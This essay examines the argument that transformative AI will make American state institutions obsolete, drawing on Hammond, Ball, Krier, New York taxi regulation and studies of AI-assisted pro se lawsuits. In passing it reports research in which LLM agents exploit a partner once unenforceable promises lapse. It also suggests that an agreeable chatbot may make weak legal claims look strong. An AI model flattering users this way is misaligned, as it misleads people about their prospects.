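# The argument that transformative AI will make existing state institutions obsolete

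## What the argument claims and who makes it

Some writers on American technology policy hold that advanced AI will make many existing government institutions obsolete. Courts, regulatory agencies and tax offices took their present shape largely in the twentieth century, when it was expensive to gather information, bargain among many parties and check whether people followed the rules. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, would make much of that work cheap, and institutions shaped by the old costs would no longer suit the new conditions. Samuel Hammond, an economist, and Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser, have developed the argument at length. Both belong to the tech right, a loose group of technologists and policy writers who combine right-of-centre politics with strong support for new technology.

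Neither has set the argument out formally. Put together from their essays, it runs like this:

1. Costs shape institutions. People can arrange cheap things among themselves, while things that are costly to arrange tend to end up with a large organisation, often the state.
2. AI changes those costs sharply.
3. Public bodies adapt to the change more slowly than companies and individuals do.
4. Public bodies will therefore take in more work than they can handle, lose their users to private services, or have to rebuild.

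### Why costs matter, and why speed matters more

The argument's economics comes from Ronald Coase, who asked why companies exist when people could simply trade with one another. His answer was transaction costs, which are the time, effort and money it takes to find partners, bargain, and monitor and enforce an agreement. Someone hiring a plumber, for example, has to read reviews, negotiate the price and dispute any faulty work. Where these costs are high, a company does better to employ people than to find a new contractor for every job.

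Hammond applies this to government in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of three essays. His example is pollution, the standard case of an externality, which is an effect of an activity on people who are not party to it. A state could in principle create property rights over the air and leave the owners to negotiate with the polluters, but a negotiation among millions of people is impractical, so it is cheaper to tax polluters according to the estimated harm they do. On this view, much of modern government exists because private bargaining costs too much.

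Ball reaches a similar conclusion without the economic argument. In *The Future and Its Friends* (2025), he writes that all institutions are "technologically contingent" because they rest on assumptions, mostly unstated, about what is hard and what is easy. His example is the scientific laboratory, which is equipped for individual researchers to place samples for analysis one at a time and write their own papers. He compares this to a baker who wants to sell a thousand cakes a day and so fits out a thousand home kitchens. A factory would be more sensible, but it is a different institution, with different jobs and a different kind of owner.

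In this argument, AI would change the costs partly through AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a person or organisation. Ball said in an interview for WBUR's *Why America isn't ready for the AI revolution* (2026) that cities have zoning rules because property owners cannot all negotiate with one another. If each owner had an agent to negotiate for them, he suggested, a city might need less zoning. He offered this as an illustration and was not sure that zoning itself would change in this way.

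Hammond also argues that AI makes it easier to find out what people are doing. The first *AI and Leviathan* essay opens with a thought experiment in which everyone suddenly owns cheap X-ray glasses. He considers this barely a metaphor, since AI can already identify people by their gait and recover keystrokes from the sound of typing. This changes what the political scientist James C. Scott calls legibility, the extent to which those who govern a society can see, count and record it. For example, house numbers make a street legible to a tax collector who has never been there and would otherwise have to rely on the neighbours to know who lives where.

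None of this yet implies weaker government. Hammond cites work by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the staggered spread of railways and telegraphs across the United States between 1817 and 1905 and found that the federal bureaucracy grew when politicians could monitor distant officials more easily. Hammond leaves open whether AI will have the same effect. Regulators might write extremely detailed rules, or their offices might shrink because software checks compliance without anyone noticing.

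The argument depends heavily on its claim about speed. The relevant concept is state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it decides, including taxing, enforcing and administering. Hammond blames the slowness of American government on procedure accumulated over generations, and the third essay lists where he expects reform to stall: interagency process, judicial review, the Senate filibuster, procurement, hiring and the public sector unions. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a government that adopted a fraud detection system. The model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up late and inconsistently, because it had no clear process for acting on the flags.

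Hammond also argues that the state would be unable to use some of the new tools however quickly it moved, because constitutional rights bind the government more tightly than they bind private parties. If AI produced a nearly perfect lie detector, for example, the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination would limit its use on a criminal suspect. An employer could analyse a hidden recording of a worker's face. Federal law restricts lie detector tests at work, but Hammond thinks that law would become unenforceable.

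Slow agencies are in trouble only if the people and firms they deal with are much faster, though, and companies are slow too. In *Where We Are Headed* (2025), Ball predicts that AI agents will give business leaders far closer control over their organisations, because orders will no longer be distorted at each layer of management. But he also expects existing firms to take time to make this change, and some to fail.

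### Three meanings of "obsolete"

The word "obsolete" covers at least three different conditions, and much of the disagreement about the argument comes from sliding between them.

An institution can be overloaded, like a court with five times as many claims as it can hear. The backlog is a sign that people still want what the court provides. An institution can also become unnecessary because something else does its job as well or better. Ball, for example, wonders whether AI models will eventually displace the federal bureaucracy that forecasts the weather. If they did, the government would lose a function but very little power. A state loses power when it becomes less able to tax, keep order, and make companies and armed groups obey. That could happen even if every government office still did its routine work on time.

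Evidence for one of these conditions is not evidence for the others, and sometimes it counts against them. Overload, if anything, suggests that an institution is still needed. An agency that dismissed half its inspectors because software did the inspecting would need fewer people, but it might have much more control over the industry it oversees.

Hammond's scenario in the third essay contains all three. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, the federal road safety agency loses its purpose once most cars drive themselves, and large corporations become as powerful as nation-states are now. He describes these as stages of a single process, each contributing to the next. Events may unfold that way, but a backlog in the courts would not show that the process had begun.

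### Hammond, Ball and the institutions they have in mind

Hammond is director of AI policy and chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-wing think tank. The foundation's profile, *Samuel Hammond* (2026), also lists earlier jobs as an economist for the Canadian government and as director of social policy at the Niskanen Center, another think tank. The foundation had a different name when it hired him, and its announcement, *Lincoln Welcomes Samuel Hammond as Senior Economist*, listed state capacity and the effect of AI on American institutions among his subjects. He does not always favor smaller government. In *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond* (2025), given to the House science committee, he called robust federal science funding indispensable.

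His main texts on the subject are the *AI and Leviathan* essays (August and September 2023) and *Ninety-five theses on AI*, which he published in his newsletter, Second Best, in spring 2024.

Ball worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy until August 2025. The Hoover Institution describes him as the primary staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration released in July 2025. He then became a senior fellow at Hammond's think tank. On 18 June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI, as River Page reported in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (2026). According to Outlook Business, in *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*, he was to lead a new team on frontier AI policy from 6 July, with a remit that includes the relationship between AI companies and governments. He made the argument about institutions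 in essays and an interview that predate the move, but anything he has written since comes from an employee of a company with a large stake in the question.

Ball told WBUR that when he talks about the American republic in this context, he means the technocratic nation-state that followed Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal of the 1930s. He means above all its regulatory state, in which specialised agencies write and enforce detailed rules. He expects the older constitutional structure to conflict with AI too, but sees it as less central to the problem.

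His hardest case is the Food and Drug Administration, the agency that approves medicines. He argues that it works from a mid-century idea of disease, in which Parkinson's is a single disease that many patients share and a clinical trial can test one drug on all of them. If each patient's disease is somewhat different, and AI can design a treatment for each, this kind of trial becomes less and less suitable. The agency is a good example of an institution in difficulty, but the difficulty comes from changes in medical knowledge rather than from easier bargaining, as it does with zoning. An agency might keep up by changing how it judges evidence, without losing any of its functions.

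Ball also doesn't think AI is the only cause. In *Clawed*, a March 2026 essay, he wrote that the republic "as we know it" had been dying for much of his lifetime, from many interwoven causes. He was responding to the Pentagon's threat to treat the AI company Anthropic as a supply chain risk after a dispute over contract terms. Gizmodo, in *'Corporate Murder'*, noted how unusual it was for a Republican to attack the move so publicly. Ball hopes for a new founding of the republic, modeled on the New Deal, and fears an imperial presidency. He expects people to reform some existing institutions and new rivals to outcompete others, but he does not predict a general collapse.

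Hammond too expects the agencies of the New Deal and the 1960s to fail first, but he extends the argument to liberal democracy itself, which he regards as the by-product of a particular technological balance. He borrows the idea of the narrow corridor from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who use the term for the range in which state and society are balanced and liberty survives. A shopkeeper who can call the police after a burglary, and take them to court if they wreck the shop, lives inside this corridor. On one side is the despotic Leviathan, a state that dominates society, and on the other is the absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order. Bullock and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans on nearly all cognitive tasks, could push a country out of the corridor in either direction.

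### A default that Hammond fears

Hammond wants a "constrained AI Leviathan", a state that adopts AI and stays within limits, rather than the state's decline. The third essay describes what he calls the default path, in which the American government "evolves minimally or not at all" while AI advances. Government then breaks up or retreats to a few core tasks, and private organisations take over the rest, including much of security. He calls the result techno-feudalism, and he describes the dated forecasts that go with it as informed speculation for the sake of scenario planning.

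In the second essay, he argues that weakening the nation-state is not the same as promoting freedom, and he compares Switzerland with Afghanistan. Both have mountains, strong local loyalties and widely dispersed power. But the Swiss cantons sit inside a working legal order, while Afghanistan's weak state left an opening for the Taliban to supply order by force. His remedy is to use AI inside government, give up the functions it makes redundant and negotiate a new social contract. He does not argue for a pause in AI development.

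Hammond weakens the condition "if government barely reforms" in his later work. According to *Ninety-five theses on AI*, an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability) is likely to bring "state collapse / regime change" even in the best case. State collapse and regime change are very different. By Ball's account the New Deal was a change of regime, and the American state came out of it larger and stronger. Hammond still calls for deep reform of the civil service, procurement, administrative procedure and agency structure, so he evidently thinks the outcome can be influenced. In a conversation with the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit, he said he expected a transition comparable to earlier technological ones but probably much faster.

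*I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*, a detailed and sympathetic reply to Hammond, disagrees with him about Congress and oversight. Its author emphatically agrees that agents with roughly human-level reasoning would probably destabilise most American institutions. Hammond wrote that Congress would need to legislate at a pace not seen since Roosevelt. The reply doubts that Congress would do this, and proposes that legislators get a few big things right and let the rest of the state react without them. Hammond also wrote that extra layers of oversight on the government's own use of AI raise the risk of systemic failure. The reply argues nearly the opposite, that failure would be certain with no such policies at all.

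### Where the ideas come from

Much of this argument is older than modern AI. Hammond traces his own interest to the Extropians, a circle of technology-minded libertarians who argued on internet forums from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s about superintelligence, life extension and the right system of government for Mars. The AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom took part, as did the cryptocurrency pioneers Hal Finney and Nick Szabo. Many in the circle hoped that the internet, AI and digital money would together make decentralised self-government possible.

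*The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, made a related forecast, and its subtitle refers to the collapse of the welfare state. Martin Gurri, a former CIA analyst, proposed a different mechanism in *The Revolt of the Public* (2014). He argued that people lose trust in those in authority when abundant information lets them see their failures. Hammond uses Gurri's phrase to describe the turmoil that followed the spread of printing in England. More recently, writers on the "network state", most prominently Balaji Srinivasan, have proposed that online communities acquire territory and seek recognition as countries.

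Hammond was an anarchist in his teens and knows this literature well, which gives some weight to his reasons for rejecting its conclusion. He considers a patchwork of small private jurisdictions replacing the nation-state, each with its own rules and each free to join or leave. He argues that transaction costs would make it hard for them to combine against an aggressor, and stronger neighbours would conquer them. Those that survived would merge, harmonise their laws, pay for common defence and sign treaties with their remaining rivals. Europe went through roughly this process on its way from feudalism to the nation-state, so the patchwork would turn back into nation-states.

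Hammond says his objection to the patchwork holds "absent dramatic technological change", but he predicts such change. If AI makes bargaining and enforcement easy enough for ordinary government functions to move into private hands, it might also make alliances among small jurisdictions easy enough to sustain. Hammond concedes something close to this when he writes that the decay of existing institutions could make a high-tech anarchy suddenly viable. His objection then depends on whether AI helps a small community resist an army as much as it helps it settle a contract.

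## Cheaper bargaining and private substitutes for public services

Hammond expects government to shrink and extends Coase's account of the firm to explain why. On this view, a government, like a company, does in-house what would cost too much to arrange by contract. In Hammond's example, private companies could build roads and bridges, but these affect so many competing interests that it is easier for the state to provide them than for everyone to reach an agreement. If AI makes agreements cheaper, the state has less to do.

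Some invented figures show when that conclusion holds. Suppose a city's own crew maintains the street lights for $100,000 a year, plus $20,000 for managing the crew. A contractor would do the work for $90,000, but the city would spend $40,000 on writing and policing the contract, so it saves $10,000 by keeping its crew. If AI halves the cost of contracting, the contractor becomes cheaper, at $110,000. But AI may also make the crew easier to manage. If management costs fell to $5,000, the crew would be cheaper again, at $105,000. The outcome depends on how much each cost falls. Even if the city hires the contractor, it still decides whether the streets have lights and pays for them.

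Hammond also points out that governments face weaker competition than companies do. A company that keeps the wrong work in-house loses money and may go bankrupt. A government answers to voters, lenders and, in extreme cases, rebels, so it can keep a function long after the original reason for it has gone.

The premise that AI will make bargaining cheaper has wide support. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect AI agents to cut transaction costs dramatically in digital markets. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, writes that AI is already "collapsing" them. One early use is procurement. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of agents built on large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), notes that firms could start bargaining with suppliers they cannot now afford to deal with individually.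 But a firm and its supplier both want to do business, whereas much of government deals with people who never chose to be involved with each other.

### A factory and a thousand residents

Pollution puts people in that position. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) recounts that before Coase, the conventional view was that the state should correct externalities through taxes and subsidies, an idea Coase attributed to the economist Arthur Pigou. Coase drew attention to private negotiation as an alternative. The Coase theorem holds, roughly, that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient outcome by themselves.

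Suppose a factory's smoke does $30 of harm to each of 1,000 residents, and the factory could stop for $20,000. The total harm is $30,000, so residents and the factory would gain $10,000 in total if the residents paid it to stop. The deal is worthwhile only if negotiating it costs less than $10 per resident. At $50 per resident, negotiations cost $50,000 and the deal fails. If AI agents can negotiate for $0.10 per resident, the total is $100 and the deal succeeds, with $9,900 of the gain left over.

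A tax could produce the same result without any negotiation. The factory would spend $20,000 to stop its smoke rather than pay a $30,000 tax. But the government has to estimate the harm to set the tax, and if it guessed $15 per resident, the factory would pay the $15,000 tax and keep polluting. The residents know better than any official how much the smoke bothers them, so cheap bargaining could improve on a tax, provided they reveal this.

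The example also assumes that the factory has the right to pollute. If the residents had a right to clean air, the factory would need to pay them at least $30,000 for permission to pollute, so it would stop polluting. The air ends up clean in both cases, but the residents are at least $20,000 better off in the second. Before the bargaining starts, someone has to decide who holds the right.

### Free riders, hidden values and broken promises

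Even at $0.10 per negotiation, the residents have to raise $20,000, or $20 each. A resident who refuses to pay still gets clean air if the other 999 each put in another two cents. Economists call this free riding, and it affects any public good, meaning something people can enjoy whether or not they pay for it. Everyone has the same reason to refuse, so the collection may fail. If the residents agree that the deal is off unless everybody pays, the last person to sign could demand most of the $9,900 gain for signing.

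*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate too much because each ignores the customers its layoffs cost other firms. The paper notes that Coase himself acknowledged in 1960 that private bargaining breaks down in large groups.

AI agents can free ride too. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three small AI models write strategies for a public goods game. Each player chooses whether to put a dollar into a pot, which is doubled and split equally among everyone, including those who put in nothing. A player gets back 50 cents of each dollar contributed in a group of four, but only about three cents in a group of 64. When simulated users tended to copy whoever was earning more, groups of four ended up with 65% of the possible gains from cooperation, and groups of 64 with 4%. The agents could not communicate, so the experiment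 shows how bad the problem is without bargaining, but not how much bargaining would help.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), agents chose how much to contribute towards preventing a shared loss, and most models paid roughly their fair share. However, they did so even when there was no risk of a loss and the group would have been better off if nobody had paid. Agents like these would fund the factory deal, but they might also fund a deal that was not worth having.

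A second obstacle is that people hide what a deal is worth to them. Suppose the residents bargain as a single body. The factory has a reason to claim that stopping would cost $28,000, and the residents have a reason to play down how much they dislike the smoke. If both exaggerate too much, they miss a deal that would have benefited both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can rule this out when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation and cannot be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions that no procedure can meet while also being fully efficient: neither side loses by taking part, each side does best by being honest, and the payments balance without an outside subsidy.

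The theorem applies even if bargaining is free. A government can get around it by compelling people to take part or by putting in tax money, which private parties cannot do.

Bergemann and colleagues also ran 15,000 negotiations between five AI models from 2025, with each side's price limit hidden from the other. When a worthwhile deal existed, the models closed it 86% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and whether it was buying or selling. The missed deals may partly reflect weak models and a limit of ten rounds, and newer models may do better. Still, these rates are high for haggling over ordinary goods, where hidden information looks like a smaller obstacle than free riding is in large groups.

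Finally, someone has to enforce the deal, or the factory could take the money and start up again at night. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a related problem with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A seller could spend $8,000 adapting equipment for one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wanted it, so once the seller had spent the money, the buyer could offer next to nothing and the seller would still accept.

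A contract can protect the seller by giving the buyer an option to buy at $15,000 and ruling out a sale on any other terms. The seller agents invested in all 288 games with this contract, but in none of 288 when the buyer could let the option lapse and name a new price. In an earlier experiment with the same structure, human subjects invested in 67% of pairs under this weaker contract and 41.5% with no contract. The experimenters thought that people treat even a non-binding contract as a benchmark for what each side deserves.

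The agents behaved the same way when Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximise profit. Each game was a single encounter, so neither side had a reputation to protect, and repeated dealings might go better. But if agents ignore promises that nobody can enforce, commerce between them will need firmer contracts than commerce between people, and will probably depend more on the courts.

### Krier's proposal and the case of zoning

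Seb Krier, who wrote *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* with Hammond and Justin Bullock, leads a policy team at Google DeepMind. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay written in a personal capacity, he imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. A parent whose child has asthma might set a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street, and each truck's agent would decide whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour were in labour and needed to reach the hospital, the residents' agents would drop the price to zero.

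Krier applies the same idea to planning disputes, much as Ball does with zoning. A developer who wants to put up an ugly building has to find a price that every homeowner would accept. To stop one homeowner from holding out for a huge payment, Krier suggests a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at a common price. He argues that members then do best by being honest, because exaggerating risks losing the deal and does not raise anyone's payment.

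This works only if nobody's figure affects the price. If the software sets the price at the highest minimum that anyone entered, the owner with that minimum can raise the price by exaggerating. If it fixes the price in advance, owners gain nothing by exaggerating, but an owner whose honest minimum is higher than that price can block a building that would have benefited the group as a whole. Myerson and Satterthwaite found the same conflict between honesty and efficiency.

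Krier proposes further safeguards. Owners might pay tax on whatever value they claim, so someone who demands $10 million to allow a development would owe tax on $10 million. A coalition that blocks a project would have to compensate the people who lose by it, such as those who face higher rents. Krier describes the institutions built on top of the agents as voluntary, but a stubborn owner would be unlikely to agree to these charges. A body much like a planning authority would need the power to impose them.

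Krier expects the state to lose some functions but keep the most important ones. If a trucking company refuses to pay the clean-air fee, a court has to make it pay. Democratic politics has to settle the starting rights, such as whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet. And the state must stop anyone who wants to release a deadly pathogen, because no price would make that acceptable. Krier calls the state in this role a "framework guarantor" rather than a central planner.

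### Agents in working markets

Agents have done well at ordinary buying and selling. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on its Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees, each with a $100 budget. After a short interview with each person, the agents posted items and haggled without checking back with the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The participants were colleagues who then met to swap the goods, so cheating was less likely than among strangers.

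Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which a weaker model represented some people without their knowledge. Comparing sales of the same items, the company estimated that sellers represented by the stronger model received $2.68 more and buyers represented by it paid $2.45 less. These differences were substantial given the median price of $12. Yet people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them.

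This is a problem for Krier, who expects competition to drive out bad agents because users will abandon them, which they can do only if they notice that an agent is bad. He also suggests that governments provide basic agents or vouchers to people who cannot afford a good agent, much as they provide public defenders, but that would be a new public service.

Markets also need some shared institutions, such as money and an exchange. Imas and Krishnan gave each agent in a group one good and the goal of getting another. Barter worked with only a few agents, but it succeeded less than half the time with 8 to 12. A central planner helped slightly. IOUs did little to help, and the agents never began to use them as money. When the experimenters introduced money and an exchange, the success rate rose to 100%. A private company could run such an exchange, but the agents did not create one themselves.

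### New York's taxis

Hammond's main example of a private substitute is ride-hailing. Apps such as Uber connected riders and drivers directly, and ratings served some of the purposes of licensing. Hammond writes that in markets like New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and that this moved governance of the market from a public commission to competing private platforms.

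The shift was large, but slower and less complete than that. Schneider (2016) calculated in *Taxi, Uber, and Lyft Usage in New York City* that by January 2016 yellow taxis were making 60,000 fewer trips a day than a year earlier, and Uber 70,000 more. *Number of Monthly Trips by for Hire Services, New York City*, which uses the city's data, puts the apps at just over half of all for-hire trips by 2017 and 74% by 2019, which left taxis about a quarter eight years after Uber arrived in 2011. In 2024 the apps made more than 239 million of over 300 million trips, according to a city hearing transcribed by citymeetings.nyc (2025), so taxis and all other hired cars together had about a fifth.

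Hammond's claim about governance fits the evidence less well. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists Uber and Lyft among the commission's licensees, along with 180,169 drivers. To get a licence, a driver must give fingerprints, pass a drug test and take a 24-hour course. The commission approved twelve packages of rules in 2025, including higher minimum pay for app drivers and limits on the companies locking drivers out of the apps to get around the pay rules.

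The commission also controls how many cars the apps can use. The city gave it this power in 2018 because ride-hailing had made trips so easy to book that traffic got worse, a new externality created by easier transactions. According to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026), new licences for hired cars were available only for wheelchair-accessible vehicles, and Uber had passed more than 800,000 Manhattan ride requests to taxis in a single month.

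In New York, the city Hammond chose as his example, ride-hailing took over most of the taxis' business, but the taxi regulator ended up with more to do. The city is therefore poor evidence that private platforms replace public regulation. However, New York's regulator is unusually strong, and cities with weaker ones may have lost more control.

### Weather, cars, disputes and certificates

Hammond's other cases are forecasts about the 2030s. In one, he expects private sensors and commercial satellites to displace much of the value of the National Weather Service. AI forecasting already works well, but it depends on public data. Google DeepMind's GraphCast model, for example, was trained on about four decades of records compiled by a government-funded European forecasting centre. Commercial satellites could supply more of the observations in future. Storm warnings are harder to provide privately,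 because they do the most good when everyone hears them, including people who have not paid. A government that bought its forecasts from a company might still have to issue the warnings.

Self-driving cars could shift regulatory work from the states to the federal government. In the United States, the states license drivers, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the agency that Hammond expects to lose its purpose, sets safety standards for vehicles and can order recalls. When software replaces the driver, driving safety becomes part of vehicle safety. A faulty update could affect every car that installs it, whereas a tired driver endangers only the surroundings of one car. Manufacturers would have good commercial reasons to prevent crashes, but pedestrians are not their customers and rely on regulation or the threat of a lawsuit.

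Private arbitration has a clearer advantage. Hammond predicts that AI judges will process terabytes of evidence and decide a case in an afternoon, which would appeal to anyone facing a crowded court. Two companies can agree in advance to use one, but if the loser refuses to pay, the winner still has to ask a public court to enforce the award. Arbitration also requires consent, and someone injured by a stranger's car has usually not agreed to arbitrate with the driver. Hammond himself observes that courts establish common precedents. Unpublished private rulings would not do this, so arbitrators would still rely on law made by public courts.

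He also expects consumers to trust AI underwriters and platforms more than government inspectors. An insurer that covers a food company against claims has a reason to monitor its kitchens, and with cheap sensors it could do so continuously, which could improve on occasional visits by an official. But the insurer cares about food poisoning because a court can make its client pay the victims. Customers also need to know that the insurer will pay. To address this problem, New York's taxi commission adopted rules in 2025 requiring insurers of its licensed vehicles to be authorised by the state's insurance superintendent.

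## Overloaded courts and agencies

Most of the private arrangements that Hammond predicts still depend on public courts, yet he expects AI-assisted lawsuits to overwhelm those courts. In the third *AI and Leviathan* essay, he predicts that emails and automated calls from AI lobbyists will flood congressional offices, and that a few years later, in the early 2030s, some regulators will suffer "de facto Denial of Service attacks".

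The phrase "denial-of-service attack" comes from computer security, where it means sending a website so many requests that the server spends all its time on them and ordinary visitors can't get through. The attack works because sending a request takes almost no work compared with answering it. Public bodies are vulnerable in the same way when the law requires them to consider everything they receive. A court has to read a complaint before it can dismiss it, and a British council has to answer a request for records by a deadline. Until recently, the effort of writing limited how many complaints and requests people sent. AI removes most of that effort, but at first it doesn't reduce the work of reading what they send.

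Thousands of people with sincere grievances can overload a court without anyone intending an attack. The court cannot block them the way a website blocks an attacker, because they have a right to be heard.

The simplest model of a queue shows how suddenly the trouble can start. Suppose cases arrive at random at an average rate of λ a month, and an office handles them one at a time and can close μ a month on average. Then, as long as λ is smaller than μ:

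average time in the system = 1/(μ − λ)

If an office can close 100 cases a month and 90 arrive, the average case takes about three days. If 99 arrive, it takes a month, so 10% more cases make the average case take ten times as long. If 110 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 cases a month and the average time keeps rising.

Longer filings cause the same delays as more filings. If arrivals stay at 90 a month but each case takes 10% longer to read, the office can close only about 91 a month, and the average time from filing to closure rises from 0.1 months to 1.1. But if staff use AI to close 120 cases a month, they can handle 110 arrivals as quickly as they once handled 90. The length of delays therefore depends on whether filers or the office adopt AI faster.

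Delays in real offices are less severe than the formula predicts, because people give up when the wait gets too long and managers move staff to wherever the queue is worst. Staff can also keep a queue short by giving each case less thought, which would make decisions worse without showing up in the waiting times.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

American federal courts are a good place to look for this effect because they keep detailed records. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation, to find out how many involved a pro se litigant, a person who goes to court without a lawyer. They also matched the cases to 46 million docket entries, which record each motion, response, order and hearing.

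The pro se share stayed at about 11% for nearly two decades, then rose to 14.5% in fiscal 2024 and 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The number of pro se cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490. Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court, rather than defendants. Cases with lawyers did not decline, so most of the new pro se litigants would probably have stayed out of court otherwise, although some may have replaced a lawyer with a chatbot.

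The growth was also concentrated in cases where paperwork is the main obstacle. Shah and Levy sorted 86 types of case by how often people had handled them without a lawyer before 2022. The share handled without a lawyer rose sharply in the types where this was already common, such as civil rights and foreclosure, but barely changed in the rest, such as patents and product liability.

Each case also generates more docket entries. In the second quarter of 2025, pro se cases produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than the average before AI. Most of the increase came from the larger number of cases, but entries per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3. In cases where both sides had lawyers, entries per case rose from 18.2 to 22.5. Shah and Levy worry about an arms race in which each side answers the other at greater length and a judge has to read all of it.

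To check whether people were using AI, they ran 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through a commercial AI detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1% of those from 2023, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and underrepresents pro se ones, so the share among pro se complaints is probably higher.

This had not slowed the courts by the end of 2025. Pro se cases filed after 2022 were about as likely to end within 180 days as those filed between 2015 and 2019. One reason may be that pro se cases are still a minority. Total civil filings in fiscal 2025 were 14.4% above their earlier average, a much smaller increase than the rise in pro se filings. The courts may have had enough slack to absorb the increase, or judges may have spent less time on each case. The 180-day measure also excludes cases filed after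 mid-2025, when the volume was still rising.

More recent accounts from judges are mixed. In New Jersey's federal district, pro se filings in the first 11 months of 2026 were more than 80% above their 2024 level, according to Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*. The district's chief judge, Renée Marie Bumb, said neither her staff nor the number of judges was growing. A state judge in Washington said litigants who used to file one or two motions could now file ten in 20 minutes. But James Boasberg, chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., had noticed no large increase on his docket, even though pro se filings in his district have doubled since 2019. He thought AI had made pro se filings somewhat more coherent.

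### Whether they win

Pro se plaintiffs still rarely win their cases, even with AI available. Among cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found that clear wins stayed below 1%, while dismissals rose from about 60% to 63% and settlements from about 20% to 23%. Because there are so many more cases, the number of settlements more than doubled, from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900. The records don't show what the plaintiffs received, but a defendant who settles usually gives up something, so more people are getting some result from the courts even though each plaintiff's chances have hardly changed.

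In *The New Pro Se* (2026), Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that look AI-written with others filed in the same period. Complaints were scored on three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots favour and a varied vocabulary. Some people write like this without help, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of pre-ChatGPT complaints that also scored highly. Among recent complaints that plaintiffs drafted without a court form, the net share was 13.9%.

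The flagged complaints contained more legal citations than the others (6.0 per thousand words against 4.4), but judges dismissed more of them (61.1% against 53.6%), and more ended before the defendant answered (47.8% against 39.0%). Among cases with a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged ones and 8.4% of the rest, but only 47 flagged cases got that far, too few to show a real difference.

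Cohen-Sasson suggests several explanations. Federal judges ask whether the facts make a claim plausible, and extra citations do not help with that. Easy drafting may also lead people to file weaker cases, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may make a poor case look like a good one. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. It may also exaggerate the problem, because it is less likely to detect people who used AI carefully and rewrote the result.

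The two papers conflict less than they first appear to. Flagged complaints made up under a fifth of the completed cases that Cohen-Sasson compared. If they are 7.5 percentage points more likely to be dismissed, they raise the overall dismissal rate by little more than one point, which would be hard to see in Shah and Levy's totals. The extra work for courts is mainly in screening, because hopeless complaints take time to read but seldom lead to a trial.

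### Whether AI caused the rise

Chatbots became available to everyone at once, so neither paper has a comparison group that went without them. Shah and Levy say they have not identified a causal effect. Jason Tashea of the US National Center for State Courts raised the same problem in Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. He pointed to rising consumer debt as another possible cause and noted that pro se filings also increased around the Great Recession.

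But that increase was nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, whereas the 2025 figure is almost 80% above the earlier average. Debt could explain some of the growth in consumer credit and foreclosure cases, but it doesn't explain the growth in civil rights cases well. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of civil rights plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 28.2% to 35.6%. A local change in court policy would not explain the pattern either, because pro se filings exceeded their 2005–2022 annual peak in all but six states.

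The AI-written text is only limited evidence that AI caused the rise in filings, because someone who was going to sue anyway might now use a chatbot to write the complaint. By Cohen-Sasson's count, average pro se filings rose from 4,152 a quarter to 6,423. About a third of recent filings are therefore above the earlier level, but the share flagged as AI-written is only 13.9%. Either AI encourages many people to sue in ways that leave no trace in the text, for example by telling them that they have a claim, or something else is also contributing to the increase.

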